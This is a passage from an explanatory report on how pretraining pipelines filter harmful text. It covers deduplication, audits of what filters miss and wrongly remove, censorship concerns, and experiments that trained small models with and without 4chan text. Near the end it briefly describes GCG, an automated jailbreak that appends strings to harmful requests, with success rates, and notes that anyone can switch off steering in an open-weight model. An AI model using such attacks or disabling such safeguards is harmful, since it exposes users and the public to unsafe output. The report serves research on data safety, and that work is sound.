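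The thread could do fairly well on this test because it also consists of people answering a question informally. It would probably do worse with FineWeb-Edu, which keeps few comment sections. Each filter removes about 90% of the data, according to *Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2025).

A high score does not guarantee that a page makes sense. *Anti-AI in the Wild* also tested text from "tarpits", sites that trap crawlers by generating endless nonsense. The tarpit text that got through the language check passed DCLM's classifier at about the same rate as ordinary web pages.

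Other pipelines vary the test by subject. According to *Beam Model Technical Report*, Reflection set minimum scores for general English and science pages but used no quality classifier for mathematics. The pipeline removed a code page only if it had both a low quality score and some other fault. Dolma 3 sorts pages into 24 topics, ranks the pages within each topic and drops the bottom 40%. The thread would therefore compete mainly with other health pages, including hospital leaflets and medical encyclopedias.

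NVIDIA designed Nemotron-CC to discard less text. Su and colleagues point out that removing 90% of the data leaves too little for long training runs, such as the 15 trillion tokens used for Meta's Llama 3.1. They combine several quality classifiers, rely less on rules about form, and use a language model to rephrase some of the text. NVIDIA reports on the *Nemotron-CC* project page that switching off the form rules for high-quality pages yields more good text without hurting accuracy. The language model might rewrite the thread in a neutral tone, which could remove the swearing and keep the advice.

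NVIDIA's current guide, *Nemotron-CC Data Curation*, lists four steps, none of which is a filter for harmful content: extracting and cleaning the text, removing duplicates, classifying quality and generating synthetic text.

### Duplicates and test questions

Common Crawl contains many duplicates because it visits many pages repeatedly and websites copy from one another. Deduplication mainly saves computing time, but it also affects how often a model trains on a harmful page. In Dolma, removing repeated web addresses alone cut the number of documents by 53.2%. In Dolma 3, exact copies made up about two thirds of the pages that passed the earlier filters.

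Near-copies are harder to find. Dolma 3 splits each page into overlapping runs of five tokens and aims to remove pairs of pages whose similarity is at least 0.8, where

similarity = runs found in both pages ÷ distinct runs found in either page

Comparing every pair among 12.7 billion pages would take far too long, so the pipeline uses a shortcut called MinHash. It reduces each page to 286 numerical codes, chosen so that the probability of two pages sharing any given code equals their similarity, *s*. It then arranges the codes in 26 groups of 11 and flags two pages as possible duplicates if all 11 codes match in at least one group:

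chance of being flagged = 1 − (1 − *s*¹¹)²⁶

The pipeline has about a 90% chance of flagging a pair with a similarity of 0.8. Suppose Common Crawl captured the forum thread once when it had eight posts and again when it had 14, all about equally long. The shorter version's runs would make up 8/14 of the longer version's, giving a similarity of 0.57 and about a 5% chance of being flagged. Even if the pipeline flagged the pair, a second check, of the actual similarity, should keep both versions. A third stage looks for repeated passages of at least 500 bytes, or roughly 80 words, and could still remove some of the longer posts that the two versions share.

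FineWeb removes near-copies only within each Common Crawl snapshot. Its developers found that deduplicating across all snapshots was little better than not deduplicating at all, according to *A Survey of LLM × DATA* (2025). FineWeb covers 96 snapshots, so if 20 of them contained an unchanged copy of the thread, it could appear 20 times in FineWeb. In Dolma 3, it would appear once before any deliberate repetition. The same applies to a page of abuse or a dangerous recipe that gets past the filters.

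Developers also remove questions that appear in the benchmarks they use to test models, because a model that has memorised the answers will get misleadingly high scores. Marin, an open project to build language models, searches for runs of 13 words that exactly match a benchmark and drops the whole document when it finds one. If someone in the painkiller thread had pasted a question from a medical exam used as a benchmark, this check could remove the thread.

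### Which pipelines filter for harm

The pipelines differ widely in how directly they target harmful text. The table's last column is an estimate for the invented thread, assuming the thread passes the language check and the rules on form.

| Pipeline | Steps aimed at harm | Main test of quality | Likely result for the thread |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | Word blocklist | Rules on form | Dropped for a single swear word |
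| Dolma | Hate and NSFW classifiers; forum blocklist for Reddit | Rules on form | Kept, without its most abusive sentences |
| Dolma 3 | Address filter | Rank within its topic | Kept if it beats 40% of similar pages |
| FineWeb | Address blocklist | Rules on form | Kept whole |
| FineWeb-Edu | Address blocklist, through FineWeb | Educational value | Dropped for a low score |
| DCLM | Address filter | Similarity to helpful answers | Uncertain |
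| Nemotron-CC | None listed in the current guide | Several classifiers | Kept, possibly after rewriting |
| InternLM2 | Blocked domains and words; pornography and toxicity classifiers | Filters that vary by source | Dropped as unsafe |

None of the listed steps specifically targets dangerous biology or weapons knowledge, so a well-written article on growing a pathogen could pass every pipeline in the table. The filters also miss some of the material they do target. Besides the toxic pages in FineWeb, *Towards Safer Pretraining* found harmful pages in C4.

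### Choosing text by experiment

The newest pipelines devote much of their effort to deciding how often to sample each kind of text. For Dolma 3, researchers at the Allen Institute trained many tiny models of 30 million parameters, each on a different mixture of topics. They used the models' test results to fit equations that predict how well a model trained on any given mixture will perform. They then searched for the mixture with the best predicted results, which contained much more science and software writing than the web does. Within each topic, Dolma 3 repeats the best pages up to seven times.

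"Adult Content" is one of the 24 topics, and Dolma 3 ranks pages in it by quality, as it does in every other topic. Adult pages that get past the address filter can therefore still be used for training if they rank above the bottom 40%. Their share of the training data depends on the mixture, which the researchers chose for its results on mathematics, code and question answering.

*Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes Datakit, the Marin project's data pipeline. The project assembled 152 open datasets with 18.7 billion documents and 25.25 trillion tokens. Deduplication removed 2.13 trillion tokens, or about 8%, and a search for benchmark questions removed another 13.66 billion. Datakit then sorts the remaining documents into 200 buckets, one for each combination of 40 topics and five quality bands. The quality thresholds differ for code, prose and mathematics.

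The Marin team ran just over 1,000 small training experiments with different sampling weights to decide how much to take from each bucket. The team fitted a formula to the results (a regression) to estimate how the weights affect benchmark scores, and uses it to choose the final mixture. The mixture can still include low-quality pages, and Held argues that some of them are useful because much of the input a model receives in use will be messy too.

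Held's summary of the pipeline includes no step for removing harmful content. Datakit does inherit some filtering, because most of its text comes from a few organisations that had already processed it, including the Allen Institute, NVIDIA and Hugging Face. But those organisations use different filters, as the painkiller thread shows, so a page that one of them rejected can still enter through another's dataset. All pages in a bucket share a sampling weight, so if pages in that bucket raise benchmark scores, the model will see more of the whole bucket, including any abusive pages.

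## What filters miss and what they wrongly remove

Audits have found that C4 and FineWeb still contain a few toxic pages in every hundred, and that C4's word list removed medical, legal and scientific pages and a large share of the writing in African American English. However, the auditors chose their samples in different ways, and some of the most striking percentages apply only to text that a filter had already flagged.

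### Harmful pages that get through

*Towards Safer Pretraining*, by Microsoft researchers, provides the broadest evidence on missed text. It used GPT-4o to sort a million pages each from Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb into three classes. Toxic pages promote harm or explain how to do it, such as a site that encourages extreme dieting. Topical pages discuss a harmful subject without promoting it, such as clinical guidelines on eating disorders. The rest are safe. Developers usually want to remove toxic pages and keep topical ones, but a word list can't separate them because a page on preventing suicide uses many of the same words as a page encouraging it.

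| Share of pages | Common Crawl | C4 | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic, all kinds | 4.1% | 2.1% | 3.9% |
| – sexual | 2.2% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| – self-harm | 0.9% | 0.4% | 1.6% |
| – illegal activities | 0.8% | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| – misinformation and other ideological harm | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| – hate and violence | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Topical, all kinds | 3.4% | 6.8% | 10.6% |

C4's word list consists largely of sexual terms, and toxic sexual pages are less than a quarter as common in C4 as in the raw crawl. But hateful and ideologically harmful pages are no rarer in C4, and pages that promote self-harm are nearly twice as common in FineWeb as in the raw crawl. Their share rose because FineWeb's filters removed much other text, such as shopping pages. If a filter removes 80 of 100 pages but neither of the two harmful ones, the harmful share rises from 2% to 10%. The same effect probably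 explains much of the rise in topical pages, since news and health sites tend to pass quality filters.

These rates depend on how accurate GPT-4o's labels are. On 491 pages that two experts had labelled, GPT-4o found 79% of the toxic pages, while Perspective API found only 51%. Of the pages GPT-4o called toxic, 87% were. It did worse on hate and violence, finding 61%, partly because it confused news reports of hateful incidents with pages promoting hate. About a third of the test pages were toxic and many of the others were difficult cases, so GPT-4o's precision on random web pages could be quite different. The audit also covered only English.

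Quality filters do little to catch what the harm filters miss. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, ran seven filters on five samples of about 103,000 English web pages each and checked how many of the sentences flagged by word lists and toxicity classifiers would survive a quality filter. A classifier that favours text resembling Wikipedia kept 85% of all sentences and over 90% of the flagged ones. Another, which favours pages like those Reddit users link to, kept 55% of all sentences and 69% of the flagged ones.

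The toxicity classifiers also disagreed about what is toxic. Dolma's classifier flagged 2,649 sentences, but profanity-check, a tool that another open dataset used, flagged 36% of these. Perspective API, at a strict threshold of 0.8, flagged 459 sentences in total. A developer who switches classifiers therefore removes different text, even if the stated purpose stays the same.

### Text that filters wrongly remove

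Filters also remove harmless text. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) compared C4 with a version made without its word list. The researchers grouped 100,000 excluded pages by topic, and only 31% fell into largely sexual groups. Other groups covered science, medicine, law and politics. Pages mentioning sexual orientation were more likely to be excluded than pages mentioning race or ethnicity. In a small sample of the excluded pages, 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were inoffensive or non-sexual.

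The researchers also estimated each page's dialect with a statistical model built from tweets. The word list had removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% in white-aligned English. The word list was not the main reason C4 contains so little African American English. The dialect made up 0.07% of the finished dataset, and reversing the removal rates suggests it would have made up only about 0.11% without the list. It remains scarce in major datasets, making up 0.007% to 0.18% of documents according to *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026).

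Toxicity classifiers can penalise the same dialect because of the labels they learn from. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, applied four techniques for reducing toxicity to GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. They then measured its perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts a text:

perplexity = e^(average loss)

One technique uses a toxicity classifier to adjust the model's internal activations as it generates text. The technique multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in white-aligned English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets mentioning minority identities. Perplexity also rose disproportionately on African American English, and the gap widened as detoxification got stronger.

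Xu and colleagues traced the problem to the human-labelled comments used to train such classifiers. Labellers unfamiliar with African American English often mistook it for abuse. Many abusive comments also target minorities, so a classifier can learn to treat a group's name as a sign of abuse. Since the experiment altered a finished model, it can't show how much harm a pretraining filter would do. But Jigsaw supplied the labelled comments for both the experiment and Dolma's classifiers, so the same errors could carry over. Dolma's developers are among the few who have tested their toxicity classifier on several English dialects.

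### Whose names disappear

Stranisci and Hardmeier also measured how filters affect mentions of particular groups. Each of their samples contained about 128,000 mentions of named people, whose gender and origin they looked up in Wikidata, an open database. They compared Westerners with people they class as post-colonial, a group that includes minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans. The table gives the share of mentions that five of the filters removed.

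| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Dolma's toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Perspective API | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
| Similarity to pages linked on Reddit | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

C4's word list and Dolma's classifier removed women's names about two or three times as often as men's. Some of this is probably intended, since the most common occupation among the Western women removed was pornographic actor. The effect on the whole dataset is also small. The word list lowered women's share of mentions from 21.5% to about 21.2%, by the table's figures. The filter based on Reddit links, which has no rule about gender or harm, would raise their share to about 24.7%. These results cover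 only people prominent enough to have a Wikidata entry.

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, June 2026) tested how four pretraining filters and three guardrails, which are models that screen prompts and answers while an assistant is in use, treat mentions of groups rather than named individuals. C4's word list flagged 76.8% of sentences mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. It flagged 61.4% of sentences mentioning women and 47.3% of those mentioning men. A list of slurs, by contrast, flagged 3.5% of the transgender mentions and 5.7% of the cisgender ones.

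The set contained only sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged, so these percentages mainly show which filter caught a sentence, not how often a filter would remove an ordinary sentence about transgender people or women. In the most extreme result, C4's word list flagged 99.3% of the sentences mentioning Central America, while Dolma's classifier flagged 8.1%. A rate so close to 100% may come from a cluster of similar pages rather than from how people usually write about the region.

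The audit also looked for missed harm in 257,210 sentences that no filter had flagged, taken from the same pages. Each guardrail classified between 1.5% and 4.2% of them as unsafe. Over two thirds of the sentences that Meta's Llama Guard flagged concerned privacy or intellectual property, which the filters don't target. But another guardrail, MD-Judge, flagged 2,948 sentences for toxicity or offensive portrayals of groups, which three of the four filters are meant to catch.

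Two linguistics students read 500 of the sentences and decided which to remove. They would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged, including a sentence on how to examine a wart by scraping off some skin. Stranisci and colleagues had picked many sentences because the systems disagreed on them, so 88.5% isn't the filters' normal error rate. The students agreed with each other only moderately. They would also have kept 91.3% of what the guardrails flagged, so a guardrail's flag is weak evidence that the filters missed something harmful.

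Developers can partly correct for a filter's bias. In 2022, OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* described filters that removed violent and sexual images from an image generator's training data. The filters reduced the frequency of the word "woman" in captions by 14% and of "man" by 6%. When OpenAI asked a model trained on the filtered images for "a ceo", it drew almost only men. OpenAI then gave extra weight to the remaining images of the kinds its filters had removed most often. For example, if a filter removes three quarters of the dog photos but only half of the cat photos, counting each remaining dog photo twice restores the original balance. This reweighting brought the frequencies of "woman" and "man" to within about 1% of their original values.

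Reweighting only repeats the examples that are left, so it would do little for a subject that a filter had almost entirely removed. The other remedy is to filter less. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* reports that making the filters less selective reduced that model's bias against generating women.

### Why most flagged documents can be harmless

Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, give an unusually clear example of how the rarity of harmful text lowers a classifier's precision. They used a safety classifier to choose documents to annotate with moral reflections, as part of a training method. It scores documents from 0 (safe) to 5 (severe), and it scored 1.0% of their corpus as severe. They had Claude Opus 4.6 rescore 975 of those documents:

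| Claude's assessment | Share | Documents |
|---|---|---|
| Severe (5) | 2.7% | about 26 |
| In between (2 to 4) | about 36% | about 354 |
| Benign (0 or 1) | 61% | about 595 |

Typical false alarms included domain registration records, chemical safety sheets, search-engine spam and source code.

Because severe documents are rare, a classifier can have a low error rate and still be wrong about most of the documents it flags. Out of a million documents, the classifier would score 10,000 as severe. If 2.7% of those judgments are right, 270 of the documents are severe and 9,730 are not. Those 9,730 mistakes are only about 1% of the non-severe documents, which make up almost all of the million. If 100,000 of the million were severe instead, and the classifier caught 90% of them with the same error rate on the other 900,000, it would flag 90,000 documents correctly and about 8,800 wrongly. Its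 precision would rise from 2.7% to 91% without any change to the classifier.

Of the 975 flagged documents, 2.7% were severely harmful and about 354 more were harmful to a lesser degree. The share of correct flags is therefore 2.7% if only severe documents count and about 39% if mildly harmful ones do too. The labels came from Claude, another language model, rather than from people, and Claude may be more lenient than the classifier.

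The audit also doesn't measure how much harmful text the classifier missed. Minder and colleagues rescored only documents that the classifier had scored 3 or higher, so they couldn't catch harmful documents with lower scores. Of 1,000 documents scored 3 or 4, Claude raised only three to severe. This shows only that the classifier seldom understated the harm in documents it had already flagged.

False alarms did little harm in Minder and colleagues' work, because they only added unnecessary comments to harmless documents. Deleting every document scored 5 would also have removed few benign documents, about 0.6% of the corpus. The loss is greater when the target is a large subject. *DETER* (2026) tested a filter that removed 99% of medical documents, but over half of what it removed was not medical. At the threshold with the best balance of precision and recall, the filter would have missed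 15% of the medical documents.

### The censorship objection

The errors above are failures to carry out a developer's aims. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, argue that filtering can also serve people with bad aims, because alignment methods in general are dual-use technologies. A classifier that can find bomb-making instructions can, with different training examples, find criticism of a government, and whoever defines "harmful" decides which to remove. They count a use as misuse only if it violates internationally recognised human rights or serves a few powerful actors at the expense of users, so not all suppression qualifies.

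Filtering is the most expensive of the methods considered, because it requires control of the data and training a model from scratch. But it changes the model most deeply, because the model never learns the facts that were filtered out.

Ball and Hackemann draw their main evidence from China. They cite 2024 reporting that Chinese companies filter "problematic" information from their data and compile lists of sensitive keywords, and they mention a "mainstream values corpus" developed by the Communist Party's newspaper. Chinese censorship may also affect foreign models. Studies have found that Western models avoid sensitive subjects when prompted in simplified Chinese, apparently because so much of the available text comes from a censored internet.

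Good evidence shows that Chinese models censor, but it mostly can't separate the effect of filtering training data from other causes. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) sent DeepSeek-R1 646 politically sensitive prompts and found that the developer's interface sometimes returned an error message instead of an answer. According to *InfoOps Bench* (2026), the provider of Kimi K3 blocked 55 of 200 prompts critical of China in the same way. These blocks act outside the model and cost far less than retraining it. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that R1's censorship persists across languages and passes to models trained on its output, which suggests that it comes at least partly from training. The source could equally be the pretraining data or later training in what to refuse.

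A study described in *Censorship Chokepoints* (2025) comes closer to testing the data itself. It compared word embeddings trained on two Chinese encyclopedias. Word embeddings are lists of numbers that represent a word's meaning based on the words that appear near it. Those trained on Baidu Baike had weaker associations with democracy and freedom than those trained on Chinese Wikipedia, which China blocks. The result supports the claim that politically selected text shapes what a system learns, even without instructions to refuse anything. However, the two encyclopedias differ in many ways besides censorship, and embeddings are much simpler than a modern language model.

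One reply to the objection is that all developers have to select text, and that they can do so openly. The need for some selection is hard to dispute, since the language check alone removed 81% of the tokens in *FLUX*. But much quality filtering may be optional. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) compared standard filters, one set of which left 13% of the text, with looser ones and found pretraining "surprisingly resilient" to the change. And developers who need to choose a language or drop broken pages don't also have to filter by political opinion.

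Researchers can document what filters remove when they have access to both the filters and the original text. Outsiders discovered what C4's word list did to minority dialects by comparing versions of the dataset with and without the list. *AboutMe* (2024) applied ten quality and language filters to websites whose owners describe themselves, then examined whose pages each filter removed. Such access is becoming less common. After reviewing 55 technical reports on language models, Stranisci and Hardmeier concluded that recent developers tend not to release their filtering code or results.

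Ball and Hackemann want developers to disclose their data and methods, at least to independent auditors, but they recognise that this won't help where the state is the censor. They also call for tests of political suppression that outsiders can run on a finished model without the developer's cooperation, and for enough competition that users can switch to another developer's model. They don't want alignment research to stop. Disclosure can't make a filter legitimate. China's standard for training data already lists its political categories openly, and the filtering is still as political as before.

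## Experiments with and without toxic text

An audit can show which pages a filter removes, but to learn how removing them affects a model, researchers have to train the same model more than once, on text that differs mainly in how much of it is toxic. Each comparison takes at least two full training runs, so few groups have made one, and the language models they trained have been small. These experiments consistently found that a base model trained on a smaller amount of toxic text also produces less of it. It is less clear how much filtering reduces the model's other abilities, and whether a model trained on filtered text remains less toxic than an unfiltered one after post-training.

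### What toxicity filtering did in 2023

*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* reports the largest early test. Researchers trained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters to compare several choices about data. For toxicity, they used Perspective API to score each document in a version of C4 made without its word-list filter. They then trained separate models on the documents that scored below each of five thresholds, and one model with the filter reversed to remove the least toxic documents.

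The researchers measured toxic output by giving each model prompts that tend to elicit abuse and counting how many continuations Perspective API scored as toxic. To measure how well the models detected offensive language, they fine-tuned each one on labelled examples and tested it on new ones. To measure general ability, they fine-tuned each model to answer questions and tested it on a wide range of public question sets. The table gives the change relative to a model trained on all of C4.

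| Documents removed | Text left | Toxic output | Toxicity detection | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least toxic (below 0.06) | 92% | +15.6% | +1.4% | +1.7% |
| Above 0.95 | 98% | 0.0% | −0.7% | +0.2% |
| Above 0.9 | 95% | −9.0% | −0.9% | −0.7% |
| Above 0.7 | 86% | −23.8% | −1.6% | −1.2% |
| Above 0.5 | 76% | −35.0% | −1.8% | −2.0% |
| Above 0.3 | 61% | −52.1% | −5.2% | −2.7% |

The strictest filter cut toxic output by half but made the model worse at the other two tasks, while the reversed filter raised all three scores. C4's word list did about as well as the 0.7 threshold, lowering toxic output by 25.6% and detection by 1.8%, but it discarded 21% of the text, compared with 14% for the threshold.

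Detection worsened mostly on difficult cases. With the strictest filter, accuracy fell from 84.2% to 75.6% on one round of DynaHate, a set of examples designed to fool hate-speech classifiers. On Toxigen, a set of machine-written statements about minority groups, it fell only from 91.1% to 90.2%. A moderation tool built on the filtered model would therefore still catch ordinary abuse but would be easier to evade.

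The smaller changes in the table may be noise. The researchers had the resources for only one training run for most settings, and their two sets of scores for a model trained on unfiltered C4 differ by 1.9 points on one of the detection tests. The fall in toxic output is too large and steady to dismiss as noise. It also appeared on the Pile, a collection of 22 sources including books and research papers, where the strictest filter lowered toxic output by 31% and detection scores by 2.7%.

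A more serious weakness is that Perspective API both filtered the training text and scored the output. If the classifier wrongly rates some harmless mentions of minorities as toxic, the filter removes them from the training data, and the resulting model gets a better score for avoiding them. Some of the measured improvement could therefore reflect fewer harmless mentions of minorities rather than less toxicity.

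The researchers concluded that developers should use pretraining to make models good at recognising toxic text and rely on methods applied afterwards to curb toxic output. They pointed to evidence that such methods work, but they did not try them on their own filtered and unfiltered models.

### Separating toxicity from lost text

A strict toxicity filter also leaves much less text to train on, and the researchers acknowledged that this might explain the weaker question answering. But the amount of text can't be the whole explanation, because one of their quality filters left 73% of C4 and improved question answering by 1.2%, while a toxicity filter that left 76% lowered it by 2.0%.

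The toxic documents may have been unusually useful. In C4, they were on average two and a half times as long as other documents and scored higher for quality. Similarly, leaving all the books out of the Pile, about 7% of its text, lowered toxic output by 6.2%, but it also lowered performance on question answering by 2.7% and on detection by 1.3%.

The quality filters raised toxic output by 7% to 11%, possibly in part because they favour text resembling books. But removing the highest-quality documents instead also raised toxic output, by 9.7%, so the researchers could not explain the effect by quality alone.

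In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026) ran the control that the earlier study lacked. They used a very small model that learns to fill in missing words, trained on about 100 million words of children's books, subtitles, transcribed speech and similar text. Automatic classifiers labelled 3.39% of the sentences toxic or hateful. They trained one model without those sentences and another without an equal number of non-toxic ones. They measured social bias by checking how often each model preferred a stereotyped sentence to a version that reversed the stereotype.

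Both models did slightly worse than the original on tests of grammar and basic knowledge, by about the same amount, so in this case the loss of ability came from having less text. Only removing toxic sentences reduced bias substantially. The control matters because more capable models tend to be more biased, so a filter could appear to reduce bias just by making a model less capable. Trhlik and colleagues recommend using such tiny models to find promising methods, which researchers would then have to confirm on larger ones.

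### Why more toxic text might help

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) take up the question the 2023 study left open. They accept that post-training only suppresses a model's ability to produce toxic text. Since the ability remains, they argue, a model with a clear internal concept of toxicity should be easier to control than one with a vague concept.

Their argument depends on how a model stores concepts. As a model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, that can be treated as a point in a space with many dimensions. Research on the internals of language models suggests that many concepts correspond to directions in this space. For example, the further the activations lie along the direction for French, the more strongly the model represents the text as French.

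A model learns more concepts than it has dimensions, so their directions can't all be at right angles to one another. Researchers call this crowding superposition. It makes it hard to change one concept alone. Li and colleagues measure the problem for a single concept, or feature, by finding the other feature whose direction overlaps with it most:

entanglement of feature *i* = the largest value of |*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ| over all other features *j*

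Each *v* is a direction of length one, so the dot product of two directions is the cosine of the angle between them. It is 0 for directions at right angles and 1 for identical ones. The formula uses the absolute value because opposite directions interfere as much as identical ones do. If two features have an overlap of 0.8, pushing the activations 10 units along the first also pushes them 8 units along the second. Suppressing toxicity could therefore damage something unrelated, such as the model's ability to handle informal speech.

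Some entanglement is unavoidable. If a model has *N* features and *M* dimensions, and *N* is larger than *M*, a result known as the Welch bound gives a minimum for the most entangled feature:

largest entanglement ≥ √((*N* − *M*) / ((*N* − 1) × *M*))

With three features in a flat plane, the bound is √(1/4), or 0.5. Three directions spaced evenly at 120 degrees reach this bound. If two of the directions move closer together, the third can be almost at right angles to both. This reduces the third feature's entanglement but increases that of the other two, so a model can represent one concept cleanly by making others more entangled.

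To see how training data affects this spacing, the researchers built a toy model with four dimensions. They trained it on strings of symbols generated by three simple rules, each with four symbols, which gave 12 features. The bound is √(8/44), or about 0.43. They made one rule's strings rarer than the others' and trained ten models at each level of rarity.

Features from the common rules had an average entanglement of about 0.8, well above the minimum. Features from the rare rule started out more entangled, but their entanglement dropped sharply and approached that average as the researchers added more of the rule's strings. By analogy, a model trained on filtered web text might represent toxicity poorly because it has seen so little of it. The analogy gives no reason to add toxic text beyond parity, however, since the entanglement of the rare features only approached that of the common ones.

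### Training on 4chan

For the main experiment, Li and colleagues trained a version of Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on C4 mixed with posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for extreme abuse. They kept the amount of C4 fixed and raised the 4chan share from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points, so the total training text grew from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. They trained two models on each mixture.

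The added 4chan posts had little effect on general ability. Among models trained on the same number of tokens, accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, was 31.2% without 4chan, 32.8% with a 4chan share of 20% and 31.4% with a share of 25%. Random guessing scores 25%, so all of these models did only a little better than chance. Detection of toxic text improved steadily as the 4chan share rose, in line with the 2023 results.

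The researchers then used linear probes, simple classifiers trained on the activations, to look for the concept of toxicity inside the models. They fitted one to each of the 384 attention heads, the components that carry information between positions in a text. On average, the probes were between 0.67 and 1.18 percentage points more accurate in the model trained with 25% 4chan data than in the one trained without it. This gain is small, but the model trained with 4chan data also had more heads with highly accurate probes, and those heads are the useful ones for controlling the model.

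They steered the 30 most relevant heads away from toxicity, at three strengths. Steering shifts a model's activations along a chosen direction while it is running. They also tried a written instruction to be respectful and two standard kinds of post-training: supervised fine-tuning on example answers, and direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more probable.

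The table compares models trained on data containing no 4chan text with models trained on data containing 10%. The researchers gave each model 3,000 prompts from Toxigen and 3,000 from Real Toxicity Prompts, a set of unfinished sentences that tend to draw out abuse, and used Perspective API to score the output's toxicity from 0 to 100. The last columns give the loss on ordinary web text, which shows how much each treatment damaged the model's general language ability.

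| Treatment | Toxigen, no 4chan | Toxigen, 10% | Real Toxicity Prompts, no 4chan | Real Toxicity Prompts, 10% | Loss, no 4chan | Loss, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 49.50 | 31.15 | 46.08 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Instruction | 32.12 | 29.07 | 31.00 | 24.84 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.30 | 16.25 | 24.83 | 20.09 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.31 | 8.19 | 20.41 | 14.28 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
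| Strong steering | 19.82 | 2.63 | 13.33 | 7.11 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.27 | 37.62 | 28.00 | 25.78 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.86 | 27.45 | 29.67 | 13.02 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

Without any treatment, the model trained on 4chan was clearly more toxic than the model that had never seen 4chan, but after each treatment it was the less toxic of the two. Weak steering lowered its Toxigen score from 49.50 to 16.25, and the other model's only from 41.40 to 36.30.

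Strong steering raised the loss of the 4chan-trained model to 3.23, increasing its perplexity from about 14 to 25. The other model's perplexity rose less, from about 13 to 18, so it is fairer to compare the two models at a similar loss. On Toxigen, the 4chan-trained model still does much better. It scored 8.19 with medium steering, at a loss of 2.85, while the other model scored 19.82 with strong steering, at a loss of 2.88. On Real Toxicity Prompts, the same settings give 14.28 and 13.33, so the advantage disappears. This may be because the researchers built their probes from Toxigen, which could make steering work especially well there.

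The DPO result matters more to developers than the steering result, because they routinely train on preferences but seldom use steering. DPO nearly halved the Toxigen score of the model trained with 4chan data but barely changed the model trained without it, and the two models ended with almost the same loss. After supervised fine-tuning, the benefit of the 4chan data was under 2 points on Toxigen and just over 2 on Real Toxicity Prompts, which is too small to establish with two training runs per mixture.

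### How far the 4chan result carries

The experiments by Li and colleagues are too limited to settle whether developers should filter out toxic text, although the researchers describe them as a "definitive" answer. The models were tiny by current standards, and Olmo 3 7B, itself small, was pretrained on more than 200 times as much text. None of the treatments included the safety training that commercial assistants get, with examples of harmful requests to refuse.

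Using 4chan also makes it unclear what caused the benefit. Its posts are abusive, but they are also short, informal and conversational, unlike most of C4. The experiment did not test an equal amount of polite forum discussion, so some of the benefit could come from learning how people talk online. C4, used as the clean data, also contains toxic text, about 2% of its pages by the Microsoft audit's count.

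Most developers have to decide whether to remove the few percent of toxic pages already in a web crawl, whereas the 10% setting tests the effect of adding a large quantity of extremely toxic text. The 5% mixture is closer to the decision developers face, but its benefits were smaller. After DPO, the model trained on it scored 33.91 on Toxigen, compared with 38.86 for the model trained without 4chan. After supervised fine-tuning, the scores were 38.40 and 39.27.

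Toxicity after steering was lowest with 10% 4chan text and rose again with more. The researchers call 10% the best share only for their model and dataset size, and advise developers to find their own. The best share could be quite different with trillions of tokens, since even a small percentage would contain a great many examples.

The researchers also tested deliberate attacks using GCG, an automated method that searches for a string of text that makes a model comply when added to a harmful request. Without steering, the attack worked on 80% of 200 requests for the model without 4chan and 82% for the one with 10%. With strong steering, these rates fell to 46% (92 requests) and 38.5% (77 requests). If the two models were equally vulnerable, a difference of at least 15 requests would arise by chance about one time in eight, so the result is weak evidence that toxic training text protects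 against attacks.

Steering also offers no lasting protection in an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads the model can switch the steering off. They can then use the model without steering, which was more toxic after training on 4chan.

No one appears to have published a replication with larger models or a different source of toxic text. O'Brien and colleagues cite Li and colleagues' paper alongside work by Maini and colleagues, and say both found that models trained on filtered text are sometimes easier to attack after safety training. But Li and colleagues report only one such test, the one with 200 requests. O'Brien and colleagues don't extend the idea to dangerous knowledge.

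Making a model learn less from toxic text has also worked. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) adapts influence functions, which estimate how much each piece of training data contributed to a model's behavior. It uses them to find the tokens that contribute most to toxic output, then suppresses their effect during training. This made output up to ten times less toxic than that of untreated models, and up to three times less toxic than established methods such as DPO did. Preventing a model from learning toxic behavior can therefore work better than correcting an ordinary model afterwards. This is compatible with the 4chan experiment, which suggests that correction works better on a model that has seen more toxic text, but it gives developers an alternative to adding such text.

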